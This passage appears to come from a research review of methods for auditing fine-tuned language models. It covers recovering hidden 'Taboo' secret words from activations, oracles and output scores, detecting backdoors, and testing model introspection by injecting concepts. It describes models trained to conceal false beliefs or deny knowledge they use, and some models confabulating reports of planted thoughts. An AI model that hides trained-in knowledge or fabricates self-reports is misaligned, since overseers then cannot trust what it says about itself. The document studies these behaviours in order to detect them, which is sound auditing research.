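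If Taboo models work this way, the constant shift may be how the model stores its secret word rather than just a side effect of learning it. Removing the shift should then remove the secret too, but experiments with mixed training data suggest that it doesn't always.

### What ordinary training data changes

Once ordinary text is part of the training data, always favoring cakes makes the model worse at predicting that text. The model does better if it learns when cakes are relevant.

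Minder and colleagues added as many as 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 training documents about a false fact. Even one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. With two ordinary texts per document, adding the difference to the activations barely made the model's answers more like the training documents. But in the Qwen model, a few relevant words remained at every ratio.

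Mixing can also interfere with learning. In the small Llama model, adding one ordinary text per ten documents was enough to remove the trace, but it also made the model less likely to accept the false facts. This drop was much smaller in the other two models. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief. A missing trace may therefore mean that the model hasn't learned much, so researchers should test learning separately.

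These results also support the precaution that Cywiński and colleagues took with their Taboo models. Citing the work by Minder's group, they mixed a large amount of unrelated chat into the training data, because training only on so few hint conversations could have biased the activations and made reading methods unrealistically effective. The success rates in their paper come from models trained on this mixture, so they are less open to the objection that the reading method only detects a constant shift.

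However, a trace can survive mixing in a form that this method misses. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' output scores instead of their activations. For each token w in the vocabulary, they compute

Δ(w) = score(w, fine-tuned) − score(w, original)

at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At every position they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and then they count how often each token made the list. A model trained on cakes may raise the score of "cake" in thousands of unrelated sentences and never come close to writing it.

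This method found more relevant words than the activation differences at every mixing ratio, up to two ordinary texts per training document, and an agent given those words scored higher. Mixing in ordinary data evidently makes the trace harder to read but doesn't erase it. Minder and two coauthors from the earlier paper also worked on this one, so they were improving on their own method. Kocher and colleagues suggest that activation differences work only when the signal is very prominent, while output scores also show small changes among unlikely tokens.

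The researchers also tried a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. Further training had taught it to hide these beliefs. Ordinary web text was enough to turn up words related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate", for example, matches the belief that reward models favour recipes containing it. But the researchers already had the list of beliefs. An auditor without it would see "chocolate" next to "Kotlin" and "aluminum" and still have to work out what connects them.

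These results may not carry over to the models people use. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many topics at once. A reader that depends on a constant shift could therefore do well on narrowly trained test models and fail on a commercial one.

Narrow training that comes last is hard to hide. The agent did about as well as before when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the version that had no chat training. This helps an outside auditor who can only get that earlier version for comparison.

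### The word "moon" during arithmetic

Bersia and Gaintseva's off-topic condition allows a similar test on their 20 subjects. They used the same method as in the other conditions to read the difference between each subject and the original Qwen3-8B, but over answers to questions such as 15 times 27. With shuffled labels, the secret word typically ranked about 74,900th among 151,936 tokens.

| Secret word | Cooperative, 100% Taboo data | Cooperative, 50% Taboo data | Strict, 100% Taboo data | Strict, 50% Taboo data |
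|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 352 | 20,800 | 29,900 | 31,800 |
| wave | 716 | 38,900 | 64,200 | 57,700 |
| leaf | 734 | 34,700 | 88,800 | 89,400 |
| flag | 3,770 | 37,600 | 5,687 | 7,557 |
| book | 47,100 | 38,500 | 50,700 | 41,400 |

When the cooperative subjects trained on Taboo data alone do arithmetic, the logit lens ranks four of the five words in the top 3% of the vocabulary. The fifth, "book", ranks poorly even when the subject is giving hints about it, so its poor rank here is not informative.

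When half the training data is ordinary chat, the four good ranks get much worse. "Moon" falls from rank 352 to about 20,800, and "leaf" from 734 to about 34,700. The subjects have still learned their words, since the base oracle can name the word from their hints 78% of the time.

The strict subjects are more surprising, because most of them show little trace even without ordinary chat. Their Taboo data may be less uniform. Besides hints, it contains refusals and some examples that teach the subject to handle unrelated questions normally. If the overfitting account is right, a modest number of such examples could weaken a constant shift. This is a guess, and "flag", which ranks fairly well for both strict subjects, does not fit it neatly.

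Mixing probably weakens the trace less than the ranks suggest. For the cooperative subjects, the average difference has a length of 9 to 11 with Taboo data alone and 17 to 18 with mixed data. So on arithmetic and similar questions, the subjects trained on mixed data are further from the original model than those trained on Taboo data alone.

One likely reason is that each subject writes its own answer in this condition, and a subject trained on ordinary chat may answer in a new style. That style becomes part of the measured difference and can push "moon" down the list even if the shift towards "moon" is as strong as before. Minder's group avoided this by running both models on identical text. Bersia and Gaintseva could do the same by supplying a fixed answer to each arithmetic question.

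### One condition with two purposes

In one part of their paper, Bersia and Gaintseva use the off-topic condition to test whether fine-tuning leaves a lasting trace, so a reader that names the word has found the trace. In another part, they use it as a negative control in which the concept should be absent, so a reader that names the word must be guessing or making things up.

These interpretations contradict each other. Suppose 30% of an oracle's answers mention "moon" when it receives the moon subject's activations during arithmetic. The first interpretation would count this as a successful reading and the second as a 30% error rate. The rate alone doesn't show which is right, because it combines the effect of any trace of the concept in the activations with the oracle's tendency to guess "moon".

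The original Qwen3-8B can serve as a baseline for telling a trace from a guess. It has no secret word, so if the oracle outputs "moon" for its activations on the same questions, that output is a guess. The moon subject's 30% would be evidence of a trace if the oracle never output "moon" for the original model, but not if it did so 30% of the time there too. The leaf subject could also serve as a comparison, since it went through the same kind of training but should not carry a trace of "moon".

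The base oracle named the right word in 0% of its off-topic answers for all 20 subjects, which shows that it has no general habit of answering "moon" or "book". But its guesses may depend on context, so that activations from a word game lead it to guess a common noun and activations from arithmetic lead it to guess a number. The baseline for the hint condition should therefore come from the original model when users ask it for hints.

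The problem is more serious for measures finer than the recovery rate, such as the right word's rank among the oracle's possible answers. For the four moon subjects, "moon" typically ranks between about 120th and 240th even in the off-topic condition. That is in the top 0.2% of the vocabulary and looks like a weak reading of the concept.

The oracle probably isn't picking up the trace of training. It ranks "moon" 238th for the cooperative subject with Taboo data alone and 237th for the strict one, although the word ranks 352nd in the activation difference of the first and 29,900th in that of the second. If the oracle were picking up the trace, its own ranks should differ too. Its rank for "leaf" also stays between about 1,600 and 2,500. The simplest explanation is that the oracle gives "moon" a higher probability than "leaf" as a secret word, whatever activations it receives. Running the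 oracle on the original model would test this directly, but Bersia and Gaintseva do not report doing so.

Linear probes on the same off-topic answers identified the secret word more than 98% of the time, but they may only have been distinguishing the models from one another, so this result doesn't contradict the oracle's 0% success rate.

Some of the information does reach the oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes on the base oracle's activations while it gave off-topic answers. The probes were 62% to 74% accurate, depending on the layer, compared with 20% for chance. As in the other conditions, though, the probes may only be detecting the oracle's own wrong guesses.

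For the cooperative subjects trained on Taboo data alone, the activation differences are better evidence of a trace of the word itself. The output layer had a direction for "moon" before this training, and nobody fitted it to the subjects. However, the difference is averaged over 200 answers and excludes what the subject shares with the original model, while the oracle receives the activations from a single answer, with the arithmetic still in them. Averaging could therefore reveal a small constant shift that the oracle cannot detect. Giving the oracle the average difference instead would show whether this is why it fails.

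A comparison model can also be used to do the opposite, removing the constant shift to see what is left. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tune a public model until its activations match the suspect model's on a small set of harmless texts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. The matched model should have copied whatever the suspect model does everywhere, but not a behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. They report that large differences reliably pointed to hidden behaviours such as backdoors, which a particular trigger sets off.

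This result seems to conflict with the finding by Wang's group that adding one constant vector was enough to produce even a backdoor. If a backdoor were only a constant shift, a model matched on harmless text would copy it too, and no difference would remain. The backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues detected must have involved more than a constant shift.

Researchers could apply the same method to the moon subject. They would match a copy of Qwen3-8B to it on arithmetic and other unrelated questions, then run both models on a request for a hint followed by the same neutral reply. If "moon" still stood out in the difference between them, the constant shift could not be the reason.

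## Comparing results across prompting conditions

The same oracle can name a subject's hidden word almost every time under one kind of prompt and never under another. The prompt may change what the subject represents, but it also changes the subject's reply, and the oracle reads activations from that reply.

The results from Bersia and Gaintseva allow one full comparison, because they applied their base oracle to every subject under all five conditions with the same question. The table gives the share of answers that named the word exactly, averaged over the five words, for subjects trained only on Taboo data.

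| Subjects | Hint | Refusal | Silent thought | Fixed text | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 94% | 74% | 82% | 68% | 0% |
| Strict | 44% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 0% |

### Reading the table column by column

The 94% under hints is the least informative figure, because the replies describe the word and the oracle may just be recovering that description. The oracle's 44% on strict subjects is partly due to refusals, since these subjects refuse an average of 23% of requests for a hint. If the oracle never succeeds on a refusal, it must succeed on about 57% of the other replies (44/0.77). Refusals would then account for about a quarter of the 50-point gap. Strict subjects may also give vaguer hints, or their activations may be harder to read. Having a language model guess the word from the text of both sets of hints could help distinguish between these two explanations.

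In the refusal column, cooperative subjects refuse only about 1% of the demands and mostly keep hinting, so their 74% resembles the hint result. Strict subjects refuse 92%, and the oracle never names their word. Either they refuse without retrieving the word, as Cywiński and colleagues suggest, or this oracle can't read it.

The silent-thought condition has the same problem, but less severely. Strict subjects refuse in 54% of these replies, and the same correction raises their result from 20% to about 42%. The cooperative subjects' result of 82% is hard to interpret because their replies may contain hints.

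The fixed-text column is the most informative. Every subject has the same request and the same neutral reply, so clue words can't explain the 68%. Guessing from the text alone can't explain it either, because that would work equally well on strict subjects, where the oracle scores 2%. The difference has to come from the subjects' activations.

It could still be a lasting trace of fine-tuning, which the fixed-text condition doesn't remove. The subjects trained on half ordinary chat provide some evidence against this. On unrelated questions, mixed training makes the logit lens readings of most words much worse, as we would expect if it weakened the trace. But the oracle's success on fixed text does not fall:

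| Cooperative subjects | Hint | Refusal | Silent thought | Fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Taboo data | 94% | 74% | 82% | 68% |
| 50% Taboo data | 78% | 40% | 48% | 84% |

The fixed-text rate is higher with mixed data and exceeds the rate under hints. The large drops occur where the subjects write their own replies. The simplest explanation is that a request for a hint makes a cooperative subject represent its word regardless of the reply that follows, and that ordinary chat data mainly changes the replies.

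The strict subjects' 2% is more puzzling, because they give a hint most times they are asked for one, so they presumably retrieve the word. All of the 2% comes from "book", which the oracle named 9% of the time. The logit lens doesn't explain the failure. On fixed text, "flag" ranks about 4,600th in the strict subject's activation difference and 35,500th in the cooperative one's, yet the oracle names it 0% of the time for the strict subject and 63% for the cooperative one. The oracle's failure to name the word is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack it.

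Finally, the off-topic zeros mean that the oracle doesn't name these words by default, at least when it reads arithmetic and similar answers.

### Four measures of success

Bersia and Gaintseva score the oracle in four ways. It always outputs its most probable answer, usually in the form "The secret word in the text is 'moon'."

- Exact recovery is the share of answers that contain the word. The check ignores capitals and accepts longer words that include the target, so "books" counts for "book", and so would "notebook".
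- Semantic recovery is the share that name the word or a close associate. Claude Sonnet grades 25 answers per subject and condition from 0 to 3. A 3 is the word itself or an inflection, a 2 is a close neighbour such as "banner" for "flag", and a 1 is only a broad category. Grades of 2 and 3 count as successes.
- Probability is the average probability the oracle gives the word at the point where it writes its guess.
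- Rank is the number of tokens that score higher than the word at that point, so 0 is best. Bersia and Gaintseva report the median.

Exact recovery is measured both by an automatic check on the full set of about 300 recordings and by the share of 25 graded answers that received a grade of 3. The averages above presumably come from the automatic check, because many percentages in the detailed results are not multiples of four, as percentages of 25 answers would be. For the cooperative moon subject on fixed text, the automatic check gives 85% and the graded sample gives 76%. For subjects trained on Taboo data alone, averages over the five words differ by at most 7 points between the two measures.

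The probability measure is slightly biased towards the target word. When an answer departs from the usual form, the researchers use whichever of the first 50 positions gives that word the highest probability, which requires already knowing the word.

The measures can conflict for the same answers. On fixed text, the oracle names "wave" for the cooperative subject 60% of the time, but the word's average probability is only 0.15 and its median rank is 1, or second place. The median rank would be 0 if "wave" were the top token in 60% of answers, so the oracle probably often wrote "waves", which counts as an exact answer but is a different token.

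For the strict flag subject under silent thought, the average probability of "flag" is 0.13, but the median rank is 308 and exact recovery is 17%. The oracle evidently names the word confidently in a minority of recordings, which raises the average, and misses it badly in most. This subject refuses 62% of these prompts, so the successes may come mainly from replies that weren't refusals. Bersia and Gaintseva could check this by scoring refusals separately.

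Semantic scoring can credit a good answer that lacks the exact word, but it can also credit a lucky guess. For the strict wave subject with mixed data, the oracle never named "wave" in the 25 graded answers on fixed text, but three counted as close, compared with one of 25 when the subject was answering unrelated questions. This difference is too small to show that the oracle read anything from the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes oracle answers as often too vague to be proved wrong, which makes lenient grading riskier.

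Ranks are the easiest measure to over-interpret because the vocabulary is so large that almost any rank looks good. Bersia and Gaintseva argue that, in strict subjects, ranks and probabilities show non-random access to the word even when the oracle doesn't write it. The table gives the median ranks for strict subjects trained on Taboo data alone.

| Word | Refusal | Fixed text | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
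| book | 193 | 10 | 400 |
| flag | 273 | 689 | 1,165 |
| leaf | 2,915 | 230 | 2,513 |
| moon | 73 | 88 | 237 |
| wave | 572 | 58 | 293 |

During refusals, three words rank better than off-topic and two rank worse, so these ranks are little evidence that the oracle detects the word. On fixed text, all five rank better than off-topic. The oracle could be weakly detecting the word, or any talk of a secret word could make common nouns more likely. The rank of "moon" for the leaf subject on the same fixed text would distinguish these explanations, because there is no reason to expect the leaf subject to represent "moon".

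The ranks for refusals also leave out some recordings. They cover 237 to 261 per strict subject, out of about 300, and Bersia and Gaintseva don't explain the difference.

I would use exact recovery as the main measure because it shows what an auditor would read without suspecting any particular word beforehand. Rank is more useful when the auditor already suspects a word.

### What 25 answers can rule out

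When none of 25 graded answers names the word, the true rate could still be well above zero. If the oracle names it with probability p each time, and the answers are independent, the chance of 25 failures is

(1 − p)²⁵

If the true rate were 13%, the probability of getting 0 out of 25 would be about 3%, so that result is compatible with any rate up to about 13%. Pooling the five strict subjects gives 0 out of 125 under refusal, which lowers the limit to about 3%. But pooling assumes that the rate is the same for every word, and the results for other conditions make that doubtful.

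The full sets of about 300 recordings contain three replies to each prompt. Replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so these sets provide less information than the same number of independent recordings would. At a recovery rate of 74%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points with 300 independent recordings and 4.4 with 100, and the true figure is somewhere in between. On fixed text it is 4.4, because the three copies are identical.

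### What five words can show

More prompts can make the estimate for one moon subject as precise as we like. They can't tell us how well the oracle would do on a new word, which is what an average over words suggests. For that, the unit of analysis is the word, and there are only five. With n words, a standard 95% interval for the average is

average ± t × (standard deviation between words) / √n

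where t is 2.78 for five words. The table applies this to exact recovery, in percent, for subjects trained on Taboo data alone.

| Subjects and condition | book | flag | leaf | moon | wave | Average | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, hint | 94 | 96 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 94 | 91–97 |
| Cooperative, refusal | 77 | 74 | 68 | 76 | 77 | 74 | 70–79 |
| Cooperative, silent thought | 85 | 85 | 75 | 87 | 78 | 82 | 76–88 |
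| Cooperative, fixed text | 98 | 63 | 34 | 85 | 60 | 68 | 37–99 |
| Strict, hint | 55 | 56 | 28 | 46 | 35 | 44 | 29–59 |
| Strict, silent thought | 26 | 17 | 14 | 30 | 11 | 20 | 10–30 |

These intervals are rough, because five values are too few to check the formula's assumptions and the researchers didn't choose the words at random. Even so, cooperative hints work about equally well for every word, while fixed text works almost perfectly for "book" and only a third of the time for "leaf". Treating the fixed-text answers as 1,500 independent trials would give an interval of about 66–70% around the 68% average, which is far too narrow given how much the results vary between words.

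The standard error for the fixed-text average is 11.0 points. Unlimited recordings for the same five words would reduce it only to about 10.9. Testing twenty words would halve it if the results varied as much from word to word.

Conditions should be compared word by word. On fixed text, cooperative subjects score 89, 63, 34, 85 and 60 points higher than strict ones. The average difference is 66 points, with an interval of 39 to 94, so this result is solid despite the small sample. Cooperative subjects score 26 points lower on average with fixed text than with hints, but the score for "book" rises by 4, and the interval runs from a loss of 55 to a gain of 3. So we can't say with much confidence how much the oracle depends on clue words.

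With only five words, counting how many differ in each direction is even less informative. If there were no real difference between conditions, all five would still differ in the same direction 1 time in 16 (6.25%), which is above the usual 5% threshold.

Bersia and Gaintseva give bootstrap intervals for some of their averages. A bootstrap draws a new sample from the data, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average, thousands of times over, to see how much the average varies. If researchers draw individual answers, the interval estimates how much the average might vary with new replies from the same subjects. If they draw whole words, along with all their answers, it estimates how much the average might vary with new words, but five words allow only 126 distinct samples and the interval tends to be too narrow.

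There is a further source of variation that no resampling of these data can reveal. Each word has one subject of each type, trained once, so the difference between "leaf" and "book" may be due to the words or to accidents of training. With several training runs per word, the variance of an average would be roughly

(variance between words)/W + (variance between runs)/(W × R) + (variance between recordings)/(W × R × N)

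for W words, R runs per word and N recordings per run. Researchers could then resample words first, runs within each word second, and prompts last. Only new oracles, trained from different random seeds, would show how much the results depend on this particular reader.

### Why results from different studies do not line up

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle named the secret word 21% of the time when users demanded it from Gemma Taboo models. The corresponding figure for Bersia and Gaintseva's cooperative subjects is 74%. A wider comparison shows that this difference does not mean the second oracle is better.

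| Study | Subjects | Prompt | Activations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, 20 words, 90% ordinary chat | Demand | Whole prompt, middle layer | 21% |
| *Retrieval is Enough* | Public Gemma 2 9B Taboo models, 20 words | Request for a hint | One token before the reply, layer 31 of 42 | 80% (includes related words) |
| Bersia and Gaintseva, cooperative | Qwen3-8B, 5 words, no ordinary chat | Demand | Whole reply, layer 18 of 36 | 74% |
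| Bersia and Gaintseva, strict | Qwen3-8B, 5 words, 50% ordinary chat | Demand | Whole reply, layer 18 of 36 | 1% |

The most obvious difference is how the subjects behave. The Gemma models answer demands without revealing anything useful, while the cooperative Qwen subjects keep hinting. The strict Qwen subjects with mixed data match the Gemma models more closely in both behaviour and training. The oracle scored 1% on them, so the Gemma result is better when similar subjects are compared.

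Even this match is poor. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from the prompt, whereas Bersia and Gaintseva took them from the subject's reply. Activations over a refusal carry a lot of information about apologising, which may hide a weak trace of the word. The proportion of ordinary chat also differs, and each study uses an oracle built from its own subjects' original model. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the 20-point difference.

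The 80% in *Retrieval is Enough* is more useful for comparison because it comes from Taboo models in the same public Gemma family and uses the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues released, which removes most doubts about differences in the base model or the oracle. However, the prompts ask for a hint, and the oracle receives the activation from a single marker before the reply. The scoring is also more lenient, since "music" counts as correct for "song". *Retrieval is Enough* reports the better result from two versions, one using raw activations and the other subtracting the original model's activations.

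Scoring and token choice therefore account for some of the increase from 21% to 80%. The choice of layer probably didn't help, because Karvonen and colleagues found that activations from three quarters of the way up the model worked worse than those from the middle. The request for a hint likely accounts for a large part of the increase. The researchers took the activation before the subject had written a reply, so clue words in the reply can't explain the success. This result agrees with Bersia and Gaintseva's fixed-text result for cooperative subjects, and it comes from models with much more ordinary chat in their training.

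The paper's own agent, which looks up similar stored activations, did nearly as well on the same task. It scored 73%, compared with 51% for a sparse autoencoder. So the prompt may matter more than the choice between an oracle and a lookup.

Scoring differences matter even more for readers that write descriptions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied published verbalizers to Taboo models built on four original models, with 20 secret words for each. Each verbalizer described the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations, and the descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. Further training on such differences made the verbalizer better at naming the secret words of Taboo models left out of that training.

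They count only whole words, so "dancer" does not count for "dance", whereas Bersia and Gaintseva's check would accept it. They also sample four descriptions of each difference and report two rates: how often a single description contains the word, and how often at least one of the four does. If a single description succeeds with probability p and the four are independent, the second rate is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

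At p = 0.2, that is 59%. Real descriptions of the same activation are not independent, so the increase would be smaller, but a reader could still score twice as high under the second rule.

Their most informative tokens came before the user's message. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations on those tokens don't depend on what the user asks. A word recovered from them therefore can't reflect how the subject responds to a request, and must come from a lasting trace of training or from the verbalizer's own guesses. This result and the 80% from Gemma both involve recovering a secret word, but they are evidence of different things.

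### A protocol for comparing conditions

The following procedure would avoid most of these problems. It needs at least 40 subjects, twice as many as Bersia and Gaintseva compared.

1. Train subjects for at least 20 words, with two or more training runs per word, and keep the training recipe the same. Include the original model in every later step. Test whether each subject has learned its word, and record how often it hints, refuses or says the word under each prompt.
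2. Fix the reader before looking at the test words. This includes its question, the layer, the tokens and the scoring rule. Choose them on separate words, because an auditor won't know the answer in advance.
3. Combine each kind of prompt with the same neutral replies. Put "I understand." after a request for a hint, a demand for the word, an instruction to think of it silently, and an arithmetic question. Record natural replies too, but analyse them separately, and split them into refusals and other replies.
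4. Check that the reader can succeed. State the word openly in a prompt to the original model and see whether the reader names it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also measure how far fine-tuning has moved the activations, relative to how much they normally vary between prompts. A large shift would be one reason for a reader trained on the original model to fail.
5. Run the baselines below under every condition, since a reader's default guesses may change with the prompt.
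6. Report exact recovery first, with the number of answers behind it, and then the other three measures. Compute differences within each word, and resample by word and training run.

The baselines test different explanations for a correct answer:

- For a text-only baseline, ask another language model to guess the word from the prompt and reply.
- For an untouched-model baseline, run the original model over the subject's exact transcript and give its activations to the same reader.
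- For a shuffled-label baseline, score the moon subject's readings against "leaf", and so on for other pairs. For a probe, shuffle the labels by whole subject before training.
- For a wrong-concept baseline, compare any reader trained on a Taboo subject with one trained on a subject that has a different word, to check for a blind spot.

I would run the untouched-model baseline first. It uses the same text, reader and question as the main test, so subtracting its success rate from the main test's gives a direct estimate of what fine-tuning adds. If the oracle names "moon" from 94% of the moon subject's hints, and from 90% of the same hints when the original model processes them, fine-tuning on the secret accounts for only 4 percentage points.

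The results can then support fairly specific conclusions.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The reader does as well on the untouched model as on the subject, over the same text | The reader is recovering text or guessing |
| The reader beats both the text-only and untouched-model baselines | The subject's activations add information about the word |
| With the same neutral reply, the reader succeeds after a request for a hint but fails after arithmetic | The request makes the subject represent the word |
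| With the same neutral reply, it succeeds equally after both | Training left a lasting trace |
| The reader fails on refusals, but a probe tested on new subjects succeeds | The word is decodable, but this reader can't name it |
| Every reader fails on refusals, although each passes its check on a stated word | The word is probably absent or very weak at those tokens and layers |
| Removing the word's direction spoils the hints, while removing random directions does not | The subject uses the word to write them |

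## When asking the model works and when it does not

The simplest way to find out what a model isn't saying is to ask it. This sometimes works, and it requires no activations, trained reader or copy of the original model. When it fails, a different question may still reveal something the model has learned to deny, but no rewording will reveal something the model has no access to.

### Three kinds of wrong answer

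Training can teach a model to deny what it could otherwise report. The clearest case is the gender models that Cywiński and colleagues trained. These models deny knowing the user's gender, yet their advice depends on it and it can be read from their activations. The researchers deliberately trained the models to have both the knowledge and the denial, so this example doesn't show how often ordinary models do the same.

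A model may also lack access to the fact it is asked about. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues had models reason about their own temperature setting. The software normally applies temperature to the output scores after the last layer, so the layers never receive it. A model can still guess its temperature from the text it has already written, because odd word choices suggest a high one, but any other reader can make the same guess. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. The models appeared to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this one.

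Finally, a model can make up a plausible answer when there is nothing to report. Lindsey found this in variants of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. He told the models that researchers might have planted a thought in their activations and asked whether they noticed one. Some variants answered yes when nothing had been planted. The Opus 4 variant most often reported "apple" or "elephant", and at other times an umbrella, a carousel or the colour blue. Models are trained on a lot of text in which people describe their thoughts, and they can imitate it without examining anything.

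The wording of an answer rarely shows which of these has happened. When an ordinary model is asked the user's gender and answers "I don't know", that answer may be accurate. To judge a self-report, researchers need evidence of the model's state from another source.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey found a way to do this in 2025, which Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) calls "targeted digital neurosurgery". Instead of reading a concept from the activations, the researcher adds one:

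h′ = h + s · c

Here c is a concept vector, made the same way as the aquarium vector in the copying experiment, and s is the injection strength. The injection starts just before the question and continues throughout the model's answer. Because the researcher injected the concept, they know at least one thing about the model's state.

Lindsey tried this with 50 randomly chosen words, and a second model graded the answers. To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, report noticing something before it wrote the word, and name the right concept. If it could write the word first, it could read its own text and infer the concept from that. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence where it made no sense, and only then changed its answer.

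Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, with the injection about two thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. Choosing the best layer and strength after seeing the results inflates the 20% figure somewhat. The models usually failed to detect weak injections, while strong ones dominated the answer. For example, a model injected with "dust" reported seeing a speck of dust. In one case, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

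The main control for false alarms was to ask the same question without an injection. None of the released Claude models claimed to notice a thought in 100 such trials. This result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%.

An injection might also push the model towards "yes" whatever the question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and the share of yes answers did not rise. The injection might instead make the model more likely to talk about, say, aquariums, and claiming to notice a thought might be the easiest way to bring them up. In a variant of the prompt, the model could talk about any concept if it had noticed nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

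These are good controls, but the ability depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey just asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers hinted at the right concept. An auditor could rarely give a more specific prompt, because nobody would know what to ask about.

### What else could produce a yes

The case for introspection rests mainly on the model's yes answer, because naming the concept is weaker evidence. If a researcher adds "bread" to a model's activations, the model tends to mention bread whatever the question is. In a similar example from Lindsey, someone pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as most answers would, and then write "love" because that is now the most likely next word, without having recognised anything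 about itself.

In a larger study, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who also worked on the temperature experiments, separated detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. According to 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, they injected 821 concepts into two open-weight models. Qwen3-235B flagged the injection up to 53.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 31.7% of the time, and neither model raised a false alarm. They found that detection and naming rely on different mechanisms, and that the naming may come from a tendency to mention the injected concept in any answer. Their rates are higher than Claude's 20%, but they count any flagged injection, while Lindsey also required the model to name the right word.

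The ability to say yes only when a thought is present seems to come from chat training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found no false positives across a variety of prompts, and detection was strongest when the model answered as a trained assistant. Lindsey had already found that Claude models without this training claimed to notice thoughts about as readily when there were none as when there were some.

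It is harder to say whether the "yes" reflects introspection. Lindsey's control counted answers to unrelated questions, and a count can miss a general push towards "yes". In an invented example, an injection raises the score of "yes" by 3 relative to "no" on every question. This flips the answer to a question about injected thoughts, where "no" led by 2, but not the answer to whether people can breathe underwater, where "no" led by 8, so a count of answers to questions like the second would miss the push.

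*Introspection or entropy?* compares how injections into open models change the score of "YES" on the introspection question and on unrelated factual questions. It concludes that these models do not introspect. Only someone with access to Claude's activations could run the same comparison on Claude.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for a convincing test of introspection. Cues in the input must not be enough to solve it, and success must require the model to represent something about its own state, not merely be in that state. They applied these conditions to two existing tests. In the first, models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input did equally well, so the task didn't require special access to those activations. In the second, models had to detect tampering,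 but they could not reliably tell an injection from a change to the input. Singh and colleagues conclude that a model that reports tampering has probably detected only that something is unusual.

This weakens the claim about introspection more than the claim that the models detect something, since even a general anomaly detector has to respond to the activations. But such a detector would be little use for finding the kind of hidden concepts this report covers. "Bread" is unusual in a conversation about injected thoughts, whereas "moon" is normal for the moon model when someone asks it for a hint. A model could therefore detect every injection and still miss a concept that training has made routine.

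One result suggests that the tests can also underestimate what a model detects. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied injections in its written answers, although logit lens readings showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works in AI models, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. False positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the prompt did more than encourage the model to say yes.

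However, the invented scores above suggest another explanation. If the new prompt cut the lead of "no" from 6 to 2, a general push of 3 toward "yes" from an injection would flip the answer, which would otherwise stay "no". Detection would then rise without more false alarms or any introspection.

The same study measured how much information the model's answers gave about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. This rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, where perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The answers clearly carry information about the concept, so they can't be random noise, but the model's tendency to mention an injected word might explain them.

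### Where a year of follow-up leaves the claim

Derek Shiller, one of the philosophers who reviewed the work on the J-space, re-examined this literature in *LLM Introspection* (2026). He reran many of the experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He also examined how often a model's trained habit of denying that it has mental states prevents a correct answer, the problem that *Latent Introspection* raises.

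Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. On balance, this is evidence against introspection in open-weight models, though Shiller does not consider the question settled. The best candidates for real introspection are closed models, which outsiders can't inject anything into. Shiller therefore says it is up to researchers inside the companies to show that their models are different.

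That is reasonable if it would be surprising for a language model to learn introspection. The earlier essay *skepticism about introspection in llms* argues that it would be. In its first stage of training, a model predicts text written by others, so understanding people helps it more than monitoring itself. Later training rewards answers that users like or that a program can check, and neither obviously requires introspection. Even a model that learned to detect one kind of internal event might not detect others. The essay concedes that noticing unusual activations could be useful, for example by letting a model direct more processing to them, and Singh and colleagues think the models have roughly this ability.

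Most of the evidence on closed models still comes from Lindsey. Opus 4.1 passed the control with unrelated questions, at least as measured by its answers, and the variant that let it talk about anything. Lindsey ran these tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so they don't cover later models. Anthropic could address much of the criticism by publishing the scores for "yes" and "no" on the unrelated questions and testing whether its models can tell an injection from strange input.

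### Asking where instead of whether

A commenter on the sceptical essay proposes a test that is harder to fake. The researcher shows the model five sentences, injects a concept vector into one of them, and asks which one. A general bias towards saying "yes" or mentioning bread would not help the model identify the sentence, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. The commenter reports that accuracy increases with model size, and argues that a right answer requires genuine access to internal states.

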